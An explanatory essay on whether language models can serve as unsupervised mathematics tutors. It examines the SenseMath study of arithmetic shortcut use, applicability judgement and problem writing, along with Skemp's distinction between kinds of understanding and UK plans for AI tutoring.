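# Language models as unsupervised mathematics tutors: carrying out a method versus knowing when it applies

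## The concern and the ideas behind it

Students now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google Gemini, as mathematics tutors. A student can ask one to solve a problem, explain a step or check an answer, often with no teacher supervising. A tutor has to carry out methods correctly and also know which problems each method suits. The concern is that a model might carry out methods well but be unreliable at judging when they apply.

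A student can work out 98 × 14 in her head by treating 98 as 100 − 2, which gives 1,400 − 28, or 1,372. She could also treat 73 as 100 − 27 to work out 73 × 14, since the method is valid for any numbers, but she would then have to calculate 27 × 14, which is about as much work as the original problem. The trick helps with 98 because 2 × 14 is easy. A tutor who demonstrates it on 98 × 14 must also be able to explain this, and so explain why the trick doesn't help with 73 × 14.

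The pair of sums comes from *SenseMath*, by Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026). They found that language models could often use such tricks when told to but misjudged which problems the tricks fitted. They therefore advised "caution when deploying LLMs [large language models] as autonomous math tutors".

### Shortcuts and number sense

A shortcut is a method that uses a feature of the particular numbers or problem to avoid most of the standard calculation. Zhuang and colleagues don't count rounding 5,374 × 2,169 to 5,400 × 2,200 as a shortcut, because it still leaves a multi-digit multiplication. Rewriting 73 as 100 − 27 to calculate 73 × 14 fails the same test, because it leaves 27 × 14.

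Not all shortcuts involve multiplication. To decide which of 10/11 and 11/12 is larger, a student can cross-multiply, or can notice that 10/11 is 1/11 short of 1 and 11/12 is 1/12 short. Since 1/12 is smaller than 1/11, 11/12 is larger. The same reasoning works for 1110/1111 and 1111/1112 with no extra effort, even though the numbers are much longer.

Mathematics educators call the broader ability number sense. In a framework first published in 1992, Alistair McIntosh, Barbara Reys and Robert Reys defined it as a broad understanding of numbers and operations, together with an inclination to use that understanding flexibly. Someone who can do the 98 × 14 trick on request but uses long multiplication whenever left alone has the ability without the inclination. Subtracting from 100 every time, even when the number is 73, shows the inclination but little flexibility.

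### Knowing how, why and when

Skemp (1976), in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, complained that teachers used the word "understanding" for two different things. Relational understanding is "knowing both what to do and why". Instrumental understanding is having a rule and being able to use it, which Skemp called "rules without reasons". A pupil who has learnt that area is length times breadth, and who gets a page of exercises right, will insist that he understands, and in the instrumental sense he does. Peter Burney, a student teacher whom Skemp credits with the story, asked a class like this for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards. The class answered 300 square centimetres. When asked why not square yards, they replied, "Because area is always in square centimetres."

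In another of Skemp's cases, closer to the present subject, a boy had learnt to multiply decimals by dropping the decimal points, multiplying the whole numbers, and then putting the point back so that the answer had as many decimal places as the two numbers combined. For 4.8 × 0.6 this gives 48 × 6 = 288 and then 2.88, which is right. The boy then applied the same rule to division. He turned 4.8 ÷ 0.6 into 48 ÷ 6 = 8, put two digits after the point, and got 0.08 instead of 8. Knowing why the rule works would have prevented the mistake. Both numbers are whole numbers of tenths. Multiplying tenths by tenths makes hundredths, which is why the product has two decimal places, but when tenths are divided by tenths, the tenths cancel.

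Skemp did not think the boy was stupid, since he was only extrapolating from what he knew. A pupil who has learned rules without reasons must separately memorise "which problems a method works for and which not", which a pupil who knows the reasons can work out.

Skemp acknowledged that rules are easier to learn, that they quickly produce a page of right answers, and that mathematicians who know the reasons often work from the rule anyway. He accepted that a teacher might sensibly teach only the rule, for instance when pupils need a technique for science before they are ready to understand why it works. But he held that teachers can make that choice well only if they know the difference between the two kinds of understanding and have relational understanding of the mathematics being taught.

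Ten years later, James Hiebert and Patricia Lefevre (1986) drew a related distinction between two kinds of knowledge. Procedural knowledge covers the symbols of mathematics and the rules for working with them. Conceptual knowledge is a web of facts in which the links matter as much as the facts themselves. Researchers on AI tutoring still use the distinction. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) sorts school mathematics questions into the two categories by whether a memorised rule could produce right answers without understanding. Subtracting one negative number from another counts as procedural, while saying what fraction of a drawn shape is shaded counts as conceptual because the student has to interpret the picture.

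Neither scheme has a separate category for knowing *when* to use a method. Skemp treats it as something that comes with knowing why. Educational psychologists often call knowledge of when and why to use a method conditional knowledge. The National Academies, the scientific academies of the United States, include something close to it in skill itself, describing procedural fluency as carrying out procedures "flexibly, accurately, efficiently, and appropriately". By that description, the boy with the decimals was not yet fluent, however much he understood about tenths.

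Whether knowing when a method applies is part of understanding or part of skill affects how we interpret mistakes. If it is part of understanding, a person who misjudges when to use a method has a gap in understanding, but if it is part of skill, the same mistake may show only that the skill is incomplete.

It helps, then, to keep three abilities apart:

- *Procedural execution* is carrying out the steps of a method correctly once somebody has chosen or named the method. Getting from (100 − 2) × 14 to 1,372 is procedural execution.
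- *Structural understanding* is grasping why a method works, and so which problems it fits and which it does not. Here that means seeing that the trick depends on a small gap between 98 and 100.
- *Applicability judgement* is deciding, before solving, whether a given method suits a given problem. Looking at 73 × 14 and leaving the trick alone is an applicability judgement.

A pupil who understands the structure behind a method should also be good at judging when it applies. It is less clear that a pupil who judges this well understands the structure, since they could be relying on a long enough memorised list, which is the burden Skemp described.

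Over-application means using or endorsing a method on a problem where its conditions do not hold. It can produce a wrong answer, as the boy's decimal rule did for the division, or a right answer with wasted effort, as subtracting from 100 does for 73 × 14. To test for over-application, researchers write control items, which look like problems with a shortcut but have numbers that don't suit the intended shortcut. For example, 73 × 14 is a control item for 98 × 14.

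A student's errors often come from a misconception, a wrong rule or idea that the student applies repeatedly. Misconceptions sometimes produce right answers by luck. In an example from Imran and Bulathwela, a student works out (−8) − (−5) by reasoning that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer must be −3 because the question contains negatives. That answer is correct, but the same rule gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the answer is 3. A tutor who looks only at the answer to the original question will tell the student that their work is correct.

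### Who sees the tutor's message first

How much harm a tutor's mistake does depends partly on whether anybody catches it before the student reads it.

An autonomous tutor is an AI tutor whose messages reach the student without a person reviewing them first. One example is Google's Gemini chatbot in Guided Learning mode, when a student uses it for homework.

With a supervised tutor, a person can approve, edit or replace each message before the student sees it. Eedi, a British mathematics platform, has tried this with LearnLM, a Google model for teaching. Human tutors checked the model's draft replies before students saw them.

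The makers of a constrained tutor limit it to working from checked questions, solutions or notes on misconceptions. Maths-Whizz, an older kind of software, comes close to this. Its virtual tutor adjusts the level, pace and order of a pupil's learning activities, and doesn't have to improvise explanations as a chatbot does. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, has commissioned an evaluation of it. A language model can also work under constraint, for example if its makers supply a worked solution for it to compare with the pupil's.

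These categories overlap, since a constrained tutor is also autonomous if nobody reviews its messages. "Supervised" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A teacher who walks around a room of pupils at laptops is supervising them, but the tutor is still autonomous if she doesn't see its replies before the pupils do.

### Use in 2026 and the British plan

*EEF launches three landmark studies to investigate how AI affects how young people learn* (2026) cites a National Literacy Trust survey in which 66.5% of 13- to 18-year-olds said they use AI to support their literacy and learning. The figure covers all subjects, with and without a teacher present, so it is only a loose guide to how many get unsupervised help with mathematics. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) is recruiting up to 51 schools for a 2027 trial of AI help with mathematics homework. For six weeks, Year 9 pupils,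 aged 13 and 14, will use Gemini's Guided Learning mode for their homework, and researchers will compare them with pupils who have the usual homework support.

In January 2026 the UK government went further, announcing in *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* (2026) that AI tutoring tools would be available to schools by the end of 2027. It estimated that in Years 9 to 11 alone they could support up to 450,000 children a year who receive free school meals, which go to pupils from low-income families. The government's argument is about fairness. It says that one-to-one tutoring can advance a pupil by around five months, and that better-off families are far more likely to have it.

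More detail came in April, when the UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* (2026) offered £300,000 each to up to eight companies. The tools are for Years 9 and 10 and cover mathematics, English, science and modern languages. They are meant to give pupils extra help when they get stuck and show teachers where pupils are struggling. In June, Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) named six companies, including Eedi and Pearson, the latter working with the AI company Anthropic. The Department for Education and the government's Incubator for AI give the number as eight in *AI Classroom Tutors* (2026). They also want the tools to tie in with lesson content, which could make them constrained tutors to some degree, depending on how tightly the companies restrict them.

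Whether they will be supervised tutors is harder to tell. The April announcement promised testing in schools "under teacher supervision", and that phrase could cover anything from a teacher in the room to a teacher who approves every reply. The distinction has not escaped people who tutor for a living. Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, reported tutors' fears that the tools would lack human oversight and put pupils' safety at risk. (The DfE is the Department for Education.)

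The government is preparing national benchmarks that test how a model responds in typical classroom exchanges. Teachers are helping to write the examples and the scoring criteria. A model will have to meet minimum standards on the benchmarks before a tool that runs on it goes to trial. For now, the department does not intend the benchmarks to help schools judge whether a particular tool is suitable.

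There is still little evidence from students. *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 2026) reported on 1 December that researchers consider the evidence base for AI tutors "lacking". The study it covered, summarised by Cambridge University Press & Assessment in *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (2026), found that AI teaching of mathematics was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

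### The argument for caution

The argument that leads from models' trouble with shortcuts to a warning about tutors has four premises:

1. Language models carry out shortcuts on request but misjudge where the shortcuts apply.
2. This misjudgement reflects a lack of structural understanding, and the lack is also present in the models that students use.
3. Good tutoring needs that understanding.
4. Without supervision, the resulting errors reach students and stay uncorrected.

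Therefore, deploying language models as autonomous mathematics tutors calls for caution.

Zhuang and colleagues state most of this themselves, though not as a numbered argument. They describe current models' number sense as largely procedural. They also hold that effective teaching means helping students see when a strategy applies and giving them new problems on which to practise judging this. They imply premise 4 by using the word "autonomous".

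The premises need different kinds of support, and a person could accept some while rejecting others. Premise 1 is about behaviour, so a test can settle it for a particular set of models. Premise 2 explains that behaviour and extends the claim from the tested models to the ones on students' phones. A critic might grant premise 1 but reply that the models misread a loosely worded question, or that newer models no longer make the mistake. Another critic might accept that the models lack understanding but deny that a tutor needs it, at least when a pupil is working through set exercises and the textbook has already chosen the method. Premise 4 is about schools and students as much as models, since a mark scheme or the next day's lesson might correct the tutor's mistakes.

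In *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning*, Delikoura, Fung and Hui (2025) reviewed 70 empirical studies of language models in education. They listed superficial understanding among the risks that come from the models themselves, and over-reliance among the risks that appear when learners use them. Over-reliance bears on premise 4, because a student who relies heavily on a tutor is badly placed to notice its mistakes.

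The conclusion is fairly weak. Caution is compatible with using autonomous tutors for some tasks or some students and keeping a person involved in the rest. The conclusion also doesn't settle whether a pupil learns more with a flawed tutor than with none, and many of the children in the British plan currently have no tutor.

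## Carrying out a shortcut versus choosing one

Premise 1 is that models can use a shortcut when told to but choose badly when left to decide for themselves. Zhuang and colleagues built SenseMath, a set of test problems with separate parts for solving problems, judging whether a shortcut applies and writing new problems. In the solving part, they kept the problems the same and changed only the instructions.

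### How the problems fit together

SenseMath covers eight categories of shortcut. One is the 98 × 14 trick, which suits numbers just below a power of ten. Another is cancellation, as in 71 + 28 − 27, where a student can see that 28 − 27 is 1 and add it to 71. In 23 + 22 = __ + 18, the 18 is 4 less than 22, so the blank must be 4 more than 23. Some problems can be solved by checking the answer options. For example, 70 × 16 must end in 0, and only one of the four options does. Others involve comparing fractions or estimating the size of a product.

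Each of the eight categories has 50 templates, and each template comes in four number lengths (2, 4, 8 and 16 digits), which makes 8 × 50 × 4 = 1,600 families of problems. Each family has a strong version, where the shortcut removes most of the calculation, a weak version, where it removes less, and a control version, with numbers chosen so that the shortcut doesn't work. This gives 4,800 items in total.

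Here is a matched pair from the two-digit set:

- Strong: What is 98 × 34? (A) 3322 (B) 3342 (C) 3332 (D) 3352
- Control: What is 47 × 40? (A) 1870 (B) 1890 (C) 1900 (D) 1880

Strong and control items have identical wording, so any difference in how a model does on them should come from the numbers. As a check, Zhuang and colleagues wrote a program that applied only the intended shortcut, with no exact arithmetic. It got at least 70% of strong items right and about 25% of control items, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

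The check shows that the intended shortcut fails on the control items, but other shortcuts may still work. A student could work out 47 × 40 as 50 × 40 − 3 × 40, or 2,000 − 120, which is about as easy as the strong item. The rules for control numbers exclude multiples of 10, yet this example contains 40. A published control for the answer-options category, 33 × 87, also allows another shortcut. The product must be less than 33 × 90 = 2,970, and only one of the four options is. So a model that uses a shortcut on a control item is not always making a mistake.

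Long multiplication takes four single-digit products for two 2-digit numbers and 256 for two 16-digit numbers. If one of the 16-digit numbers is 2 less than a power of ten, the shortcut still only requires doubling the other number and subtracting. Noticing such structure should therefore save a solver more work as the numbers get longer.

### Three prompts and five models

Zhuang and colleagues used three prompts. With the *step-by-step prompt*, they asked the model to show its reasoning step by step, then pick an option. With the *number-sense prompt*, they asked it to use "only easy calculations", to rely on intuition, number sense and estimation, and to keep its reasoning brief. With the *no-shortcuts prompt*, they asked for precise, digit-by-digit arithmetic and ruled out estimation, rounding and shortcuts.

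The number-sense prompt doesn't name a shortcut, so a model still has to find one that fits the numbers. A good score therefore takes a little more than procedural execution as defined earlier. A model that responds to the step-by-step prompt with long multiplication has done roughly what the researchers asked, so that prompt isn't neutral either. In this experiment, "unprompted" shortcut use means use under the step-by-step prompt. None of the three prompts simply posed the question, as a pupil might.

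The five models were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B from Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta. The 8B and 30B are the number of parameters in billions, a rough guide to a model's size. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. All five models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 80 competition problems. All four got at least 95% right, but when asked for several methods per problem, they found fewer than a collection of human solutions contained.

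### How often the models used shortcuts

A sentence or two of instruction greatly changed how often the models used a shortcut on strong four-digit items. With the step-by-step prompt, they used one in 20% to 39% of their replies. The number-sense prompt raised every model's rate by 47 to 50 percentage points, to between 68% and 86%. With the no-shortcuts prompt, no model's rate was above 9%.

Models also used shortcuts unprompted more often when the numbers were longer. Rates ranged from 16% to 30% on two-digit items and from 37% to 59% on sixteen-digit items. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that models increasingly discover shortcuts on their own as problems get harder.

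The control items provide more evidence about choosing. Under the step-by-step prompt, all five models used shortcuts less often on four-digit controls than on the matching strong items. The difference was usually modest, but GPT-4.1-mini used them on 20% of strong items and only 1% of controls, which looks like good selection. Under the number-sense prompt, however, it used them on 68% of strong items and 70% of controls. The other models also made little or no distinction under that prompt, using shortcuts on 69% to 92% of controls.

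This is probably partly over-application. But the researchers had just told the models to use only easy calculations, and a model that obeys on a control item will look for an easy route even if no good one exists. The result shows that the instruction overrides whatever selectivity the models had. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if asked neutrally to pick the best method.

### Whether the shortcuts helped

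The table gives the percentage of strong items each model got right, first with the step-by-step prompt and then with the number-sense prompt.

| Model | 2 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits | 16 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99 → 100 | 88 → 96 | 80 → 95 | 74 → 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88 → 92 | 78 → 84 | 75 → 82 | 67 → 70 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 → 100 | 68 → 73 | 57 → 74 | 48 → 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97 → 98 | 74 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 56 → 56 |
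| Llama-3.1-8B | 82 → 74 | 66 → 59 | 62 → 57 | 51 → 55 |

GPT-4.1-mini gained 15 points in accuracy at eight digits and Qwen3-30B gained 17. The two 8-billion-parameter models changed their method as much as the others, but their accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell. The main exception was a 4-point gain for Llama at sixteen digits. On strong four-digit items, Llama's shortcut use rose from 31% to 78% while its accuracy fell by 7 points. So the claim that models can carry out shortcuts on request holds for three of the five. The other two produced what looked like shortcuts, but mostly without getting more answers right.

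Raw gains are awkward to compare when the starting points differ, because a model that already gets 99% right can gain only one point. Zhuang and colleagues therefore also report a normalised gain:

normalised gain = (prompted accuracy − unprompted accuracy) / (1 − unprompted accuracy)

The denominator is the share of items the model got wrong under the step-by-step prompt, so the result is the proportion by which the new prompt reduced the error rate. The largest gain was in fraction comparison. On eight-digit items, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 32% to 84%, a normalised gain of (0.84 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32), or about 0.76. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 46% to 66% in the same category, a normalised gain of about 0.37.

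The measure can reverse a ranking. Across all strong eight-digit items, Qwen3-30B's 17-point gain becomes about 0.40 and GPT-4.1-mini's 15-point gain becomes 0.75, because GPT-4.1-mini had much less room to improve. The measure also exaggerates losses by models that start near 100%. A fall from 98% to 96% gives −1, although it means two more wrong answers in a hundred.

Some shortcuts brought no benefit. On eight-digit problems about estimating the size of a product, GPT-4o-mini did 2 points worse with the number-sense prompt, perhaps because rounding introduced errors. On four-digit items overall, it did best when the researchers forbade shortcuts and it used careful long multiplication. It then got about 90% of strong items and 87% of controls right, compared with 84% and 63% with the number-sense prompt.

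### Habit or inability

The simplest explanation for why models often don't use shortcuts they are capable of using is that writing out every step is a habit of style. The step-by-step prompt encourages this habit, and the ability to use shortcuts appears as soon as the instructions change. Zhuang and colleagues describe the ability as latent. They also found replies in which a model began with the standard method and identified the structure partway through. Given 3,456 + 7,891 − 7,889, GPT-4o-mini identified midway that the last two numbers differ by 2. Qwen3-30B frequently rewrote 99 × 37 as (100 − 1) × 37 without encouragement.

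Children behave somewhat similarly. In *Flexibility and Adaptivity in Arithmetic Strategy Use*, Hickendorff (2022) gave 147 Dutch third graders subtraction problems that included four suited to a shortcut, such as 68 − 19, which is easier as 68 − 20 + 1. Unprompted, 95% of the children never used the fitting shortcut. When they later saw four worked solutions to each of four such problems and had to choose the best, nearly half picked the shortcut at least once, but a child choosing at random would do so about 68% of the time. Better evidence of unused knowledge comes from another task, in which Hickendorff supplied the first step of a method and asked the children to finish it. In that task, 24 children who had never used the rounding shortcut themselves completed it correctly.

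Hickendorff also had each child solve the problems both with the shortcut and with another method, usually the one the child had chosen before. The rounding shortcut was the quickest way to a right answer in only 39% of cases. A shortcut with fewer steps isn't necessarily the best choice for a solver who finds those steps hard. The same applies to Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy on strong four-digit items fell when it used more shortcuts. Its tendency to use the long method was therefore fairly sensible on those items.

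Habit is only part of the explanation, however. On problems that can be solved by looking at the answer options, GPT-4o-mini never eliminated options in its step-by-step replies to four-digit problems, but did so in 60% of its replies to the number-sense prompt. Llama did so in only 4% of its replies, even with the number-sense prompt. If Llama could use this shortcut but didn't by default, a prompt that explicitly encouraged easy methods should have made it do so more often.

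Harder puzzles provide related evidence. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 242 mathematical and 236 logical brainteasers, many of which have both a neat solution and a laborious one. The models sometimes tried possibilities one after another where the human solution used an insight. Hints and a prompt that discouraged brute force both made this less common, which fits the habit explanation. But models also used brute force more often on the puzzles whose human solution they couldn't accurately summarise, and a mere habit of style should not depend on whether the model can follow the neat solution.

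The most likely answer is a mixture of causes that varies by model and shortcut. Habit seems enough to explain how GPT-4.1-mini handles the near-100 trick, but not how Llama handles the elimination of options.

### Who counted the shortcuts

All the figures for shortcut use depend on how the method in each reply was classified. Zhuang and colleagues classified the replies with GPT-4.1-mini, which was also one of the five models being tested.

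The judge's instructions list approximation and skipped steps as signs of a shortcut, and exclude replies that "calculate exact values". But turning 98 × 34 into 3,400 − 68 does calculate an exact value, so a judge that followed the instructions literally could classify the benchmark's own leading example as ordinary computation.

To check the judge, one person labelled 100 replies to four-digit items, 20 from each model. This annotator found shortcuts in 40% of step-by-step replies and 88% of number-sense replies. These figures were somewhat higher than the judge's, partly because the annotator counted rounding 3,207 to 3,200 as a shortcut, while the judge tended to accept rounding only to powers of ten. A simple count of shortcut-related words gave 46% and 87%. By all three measures, the number-sense prompt raised shortcut use by more than 40 points, so that finding looks secure.

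The finer comparisons are less reliable. The researchers split the 100 replies into 20 groups by model, prompt and type of item, and the judge's rates correlated with the annotator's at 0.85. With only five replies in each group, one disagreement moves a group's rate by 20 points, and the judge's and annotator's rates differed by 18.7 points on average. The correlation also comes largely from the gap between the two prompts, which any reasonably competent judge would detect. It doesn't establish that the judge could tell a model with a 20% rate from one with 39%, or detect a small difference between strong items and controls.

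Other researchers have checked this kind of labelling more thoroughly. In the Dutch study, a second researcher independently recoded 232 solutions and agreed with the first on 87% of them. Yang and colleagues had two AI models label 924 solutions. People settled the 184 disagreements, then checked samples of the labels the models agreed on.

### The 512-token limit

Zhuang and colleagues capped each reply at 512 tokens (a token is a short chunk of text, often a word or a few digits). A model that reaches the cap before giving its answer will usually be marked wrong, even if its working was correct. The number-sense prompt asks for brief reasoning and shortcuts take fewer steps, so some of the improvement in accuracy might have come from more replies finishing within the cap.

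This is a possible confound, but nobody has shown that it affected the main comparison. Zhuang and colleagues report that with the no-shortcuts prompt, which produces the longest working, the Qwen and Llama models ran out of room on 30% to 60% of items. Long step-by-step replies could also have run out of room, though less often. Fraction comparison, the category with the largest gain, is especially at risk because cross-multiplying eight-digit fractions means writing out two long multiplications.

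The control items partly test whether the gains came from the intended shortcuts or from shorter replies. The shortcuts should help strong items more than controls, while shorter replies should help both. At eight digits, Qwen3-30B gained 17 points on strong items and 5 on controls, which supports the shortcut explanation. But GPT-4.1-mini gained 15 on strong items and 18 on controls, and GPT-4o-mini gained 7 on each. At sixteen digits, Qwen3-30B also gained about equally, with 12 on strong items and 13 on controls. Zhuang and colleagues interpret GPT-4.1-mini's similar gains on both as a sign that its reasoning improved in general, but avoiding the cap or finding unintended shortcuts, like the one for 47 × 40, would produce much the same pattern.

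At four digits, the cap probably mattered little for the OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini got about 90% of strong items right when it had to write out every digit, which it could hardly have done if it had often hit the cap. At that length, the number-sense prompt raised its accuracy by 6 points on strong items and lowered it by 2 on controls, which is better evidence that the shortcuts themselves helped.

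Experiments on other problems suggest that the effect of a token cap depends heavily on the model. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that tight caps sharply reduced accuracy for models trained to reason at length before answering, while other models stayed fairly stable. The OpenAI and Llama models in SenseMath are of the more stable type. Users can switch Qwen3's long reasoning on or off, and its near-perfect scores on two-digit problems suggest that the long reasoning was off. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising a cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none, but raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 on another test changed almost nothing. A cap of 512 tokens falls within the first range, where raising the cap clearly helped, but below the second.

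Rerunning SenseMath with a higher token limit would be an easy way to settle the question. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) tested seven limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens, and reported accuracy separately for the replies each model finished and for the problems every model finished. If GPT-4.1-mini's 15-point gain at eight digits persisted in a rerun that used this method, brevity could no longer explain it.

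## Judging when a shortcut applies and writing problems that show it

The other half of premise 1 is that models misjudge where shortcuts fit. The shortcut counts from the solving part of SenseMath are only indirect evidence of this because the prompts strongly influenced them. Zhuang and colleagues therefore also asked the models to judge whether a shortcut applies without solving the problem. They then had the models write new problems. This uses the same knowledge in reverse, because the model must find numbers that suit a shortcut and others that don't.

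### Asking whether there is a quick way

The applicability task had 251 items. For each one, the model had to judge whether it could solve the problem "significantly faster using mental math or a clever observation" than by working step by step. It answered yes or no, then gave a one-sentence reason. The correct answer was yes for strong items and no for controls.

| Model | Overall score | Strong items accepted | Controls rejected | Discrimination |
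|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65% | 89% | 16% | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 98% | 0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | 64% | 97% | 4% | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 83% | 21% | 0.04 |

The last column is not in the paper. It comes from a simple formula:

discrimination = share of strong items accepted + share of controls rejected − 1

The score is the share of strong items to which a model answers yes, minus the share of controls to which it answers yes. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge who always answers yes scores 0, and one who tosses a coin scores 0 on average. GPT-4.1-mini answered yes to 89% of strong items and 84% of controls, for a score of 0.05.

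The overall scores make the models look much better than this. GPT-4o-mini accepted every problem and scored 66%, so "yes" must have been the right answer for about two-thirds of the items. A program that always answered "yes" would have tied with GPT-4o-mini and beaten the other four models. The differences in discrimination are also too small to rank the models, because with only about 85 controls, chance could easily move a score by 0.05 in either direction.

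### Whether the yes answers were wrong

Zhuang and colleagues attribute the yes answers to "over-rationalisation". They say a model can always construct a plausible story about a shortcut, and so can't reject a control. But the prompt asked for the verdict before the reason, and language models write their replies in order, so the written reason came too late to affect the verdict. Models that could work on the problem before answering might judge better, or they might use that work to construct the same kind of story.

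Yes-or-no answers also don't show whether a model judges poorly or is just lenient. Suppose a model rates 98 × 14 as very suitable for a shortcut and 73 × 14 as slightly suitable, and answers yes whenever a problem is at all suitable. Its discrimination would be 0 even though it ranks the two problems correctly. Asking which problem suits a shortcut better would reveal that ranking. GPT-4.1-mini might do well on such a test, since under the step-by-step prompt it almost never used shortcuts on four-digit controls. But it was less selective with eight-digit numbers, using shortcuts on 46% of strong items and 37% of controls.

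A more serious objection is that some of the yes answers may have been right. The question covered any clever observation, and some controls, such as 47 × 40, have shortcuts that the researchers didn't intend. Another control, 71 + 28 − 118, has no pair of numbers that nearly cancel, but 71 + 28 is 99 and 118 is 19 more than that, so the answer is −19. The product 33 × 87 must end in 1, because 3 × 7 = 21, which rules out two of the four answer options, although the paper states that none can be eliminated.

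This objection can explain a low score only up to a point. Suppose a fraction *q* of the controls have a quick route that the researchers didn't intend. A perfect judge would accept those and reject the rest, for a discrimination of 1 + (1 − *q*) − 1 = 1 − *q*, so it would score as low as 0.05 only if 95% of the controls had such a route. That is just about believable for two-digit numbers, since most sums with them can be done in the head, but hard to believe for the product of two 16-digit numbers with no obvious structure. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how many of the 251 items used short numbers.

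People could settle this by attempting the controls and recording any quick routes. The researchers could also ask about a named shortcut, such as subtracting from 100, rather than about any clever observation. For now, the finding is narrower than the paper's phrase "severely misused" suggests. A one-word verdict from any of these five models gave almost no information about whether the intended shortcut would work.

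### Recognising a shortcut in a finished solution

The models did better when the problem came with a solution. In an 80-item labelling task, Zhuang and colleagues showed a model a problem and its solution and asked whether the solution used a shortcut or ordinary computation. The prompt defined both terms.

GPT-4.1-mini correctly labelled 91% of the shortcut solutions and 92% of the computations, for a discrimination of 0.83. GPT-4o-mini correctly labelled 94% and 58%, for a discrimination of 0.52. Its overall score was 70%, which implies that about a third of the solutions used shortcuts, so answering "computation" every time would have scored about 67%. GPT-4o-mini's overall score therefore makes it look almost useless at the task, although it had some ability to tell the two kinds of solution apart. In the applicability task, a similar overall score came with no discrimination at all.

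The paper's text reports performance on this task as "91–100% for most models", but its table gives results only for the two GPT models (91% and 70%), not the other three. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that models can identify a shortcut afterwards but can't reliably predict when one is appropriate. The table supports that contrast well for GPT-4.1-mini but less well for GPT-4o-mini, which called 42% of ordinary computations shortcuts.

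Labelling a method is also a different kind of task from judging whether it was a sensible choice, because a model can look for the evidence, such as rounding or cancellation, in the pupil's working. If a pupil rewrites 73 × 14 as 1,400 − 27 × 14, a tutor can correctly recognise the subtract-from-100 method and still not notice that it saved the pupil no work.

### A wrong verdict and a wrong answer

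A model that wrongly identifies a shortcut in a problem may still solve the problem correctly. The table gives the percentage of control items each model got right, first with the step-by-step prompt and then with the number-sense prompt, which told the models to use only easy calculations.

| Model | 2 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits | 16 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99 → 100 | 76 → 83 | 65 → 83 | 60 → 69 |
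| GPT-4o-mini | 85 → 87 | 65 → 63 | 55 → 62 | 46 → 51 |
| Qwen3-30B | 98 → 100 | 56 → 56 | 47 → 52 | 31 → 44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98 → 95 | 65 → 53 | 59 → 52 | 50 → 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 → 68 | 58 → 55 | 51 → 50 | 33 → 42 |

GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-8B gave similarly poor verdicts in the applicability task, accepting 84% and 100% of controls. Yet when the researchers encouraged shortcuts, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on controls rose at every length, while Qwen3-8B's fell at every length. Qwen3-8B lost 12 points at four digits and 16 at sixteen digits. (The paper's summary gives the largest loss as 12 points, which its own full results contradict.)

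Whatever the reason for its gains, GPT-4.1-mini got more answers right even though it too readily judged that shortcuts applied. Over-application is most damaging when it accompanies more wrong answers, as it did for Qwen3-8B.

A pupil who asks GPT-4.1-mini for the answer to a control item would usually get the right one. But a pupil who asks whether there is a quick way to do it would probably be told yes, whether or not there is one. Tests that mark only final answers detect wrong answers but miss false claims that a shortcut exists.

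### Writing a matched pair

For the problem-writing task, Zhuang and colleagues gave each model the name and description of a shortcut category and one example pair, with explanations. The model had to write a new pair, with a strong problem where the shortcut works and a control where it fails. Each model received 96 prompts.

A program then ran six checks on each pair. The first five covered the answers to both problems, whether the shortcut worked on the strong problem, whether it failed on the control, and whether the two problems matched in form and size. The sixth checked that the pair was new and had numbers of the right length. The table gives the percentage of pairs that passed each of the first five checks and the percentage that passed all six.

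| Model | Strong answer right | Control answer right | Shortcut works on strong | Shortcut fails on control | Pair matches | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 65 | 73 | 66 | 87 | 76 | 24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69 | 64 | 55 | 83 | 71 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70 | 79 | 67 | 80 | 75 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 48 | 46 | 82 | 73 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51 | 46 | 38 | 83 | 52 | 2 |

The models had less trouble writing a problem that a shortcut doesn't fit than one that it fits. This is unsurprising, since most pairs of numbers have no structure that a shortcut could use.

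The figures in the last column are low partly because a pair had to pass every check. A model that passed each of five independent checks 75% of the time would pass all five only 24% of the time. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge this and report that, depending on the model, 54% to 75% of pairs passed four or five of the six checks. But a pair with one fault can still be useless to a pupil, particularly if the fault is a wrong answer.

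They also rank the abilities, with using shortcuts well ahead of judging when they apply, and judging ahead of writing problems. The second part of that ranking doesn't follow from the results, because the models did better at writing problems than at judging when each is compared with chance. They judged whether a shortcut applied no better than chance, but 24% of the problem pairs they wrote passed all six checks, which a pair built from random numbers would almost never do.

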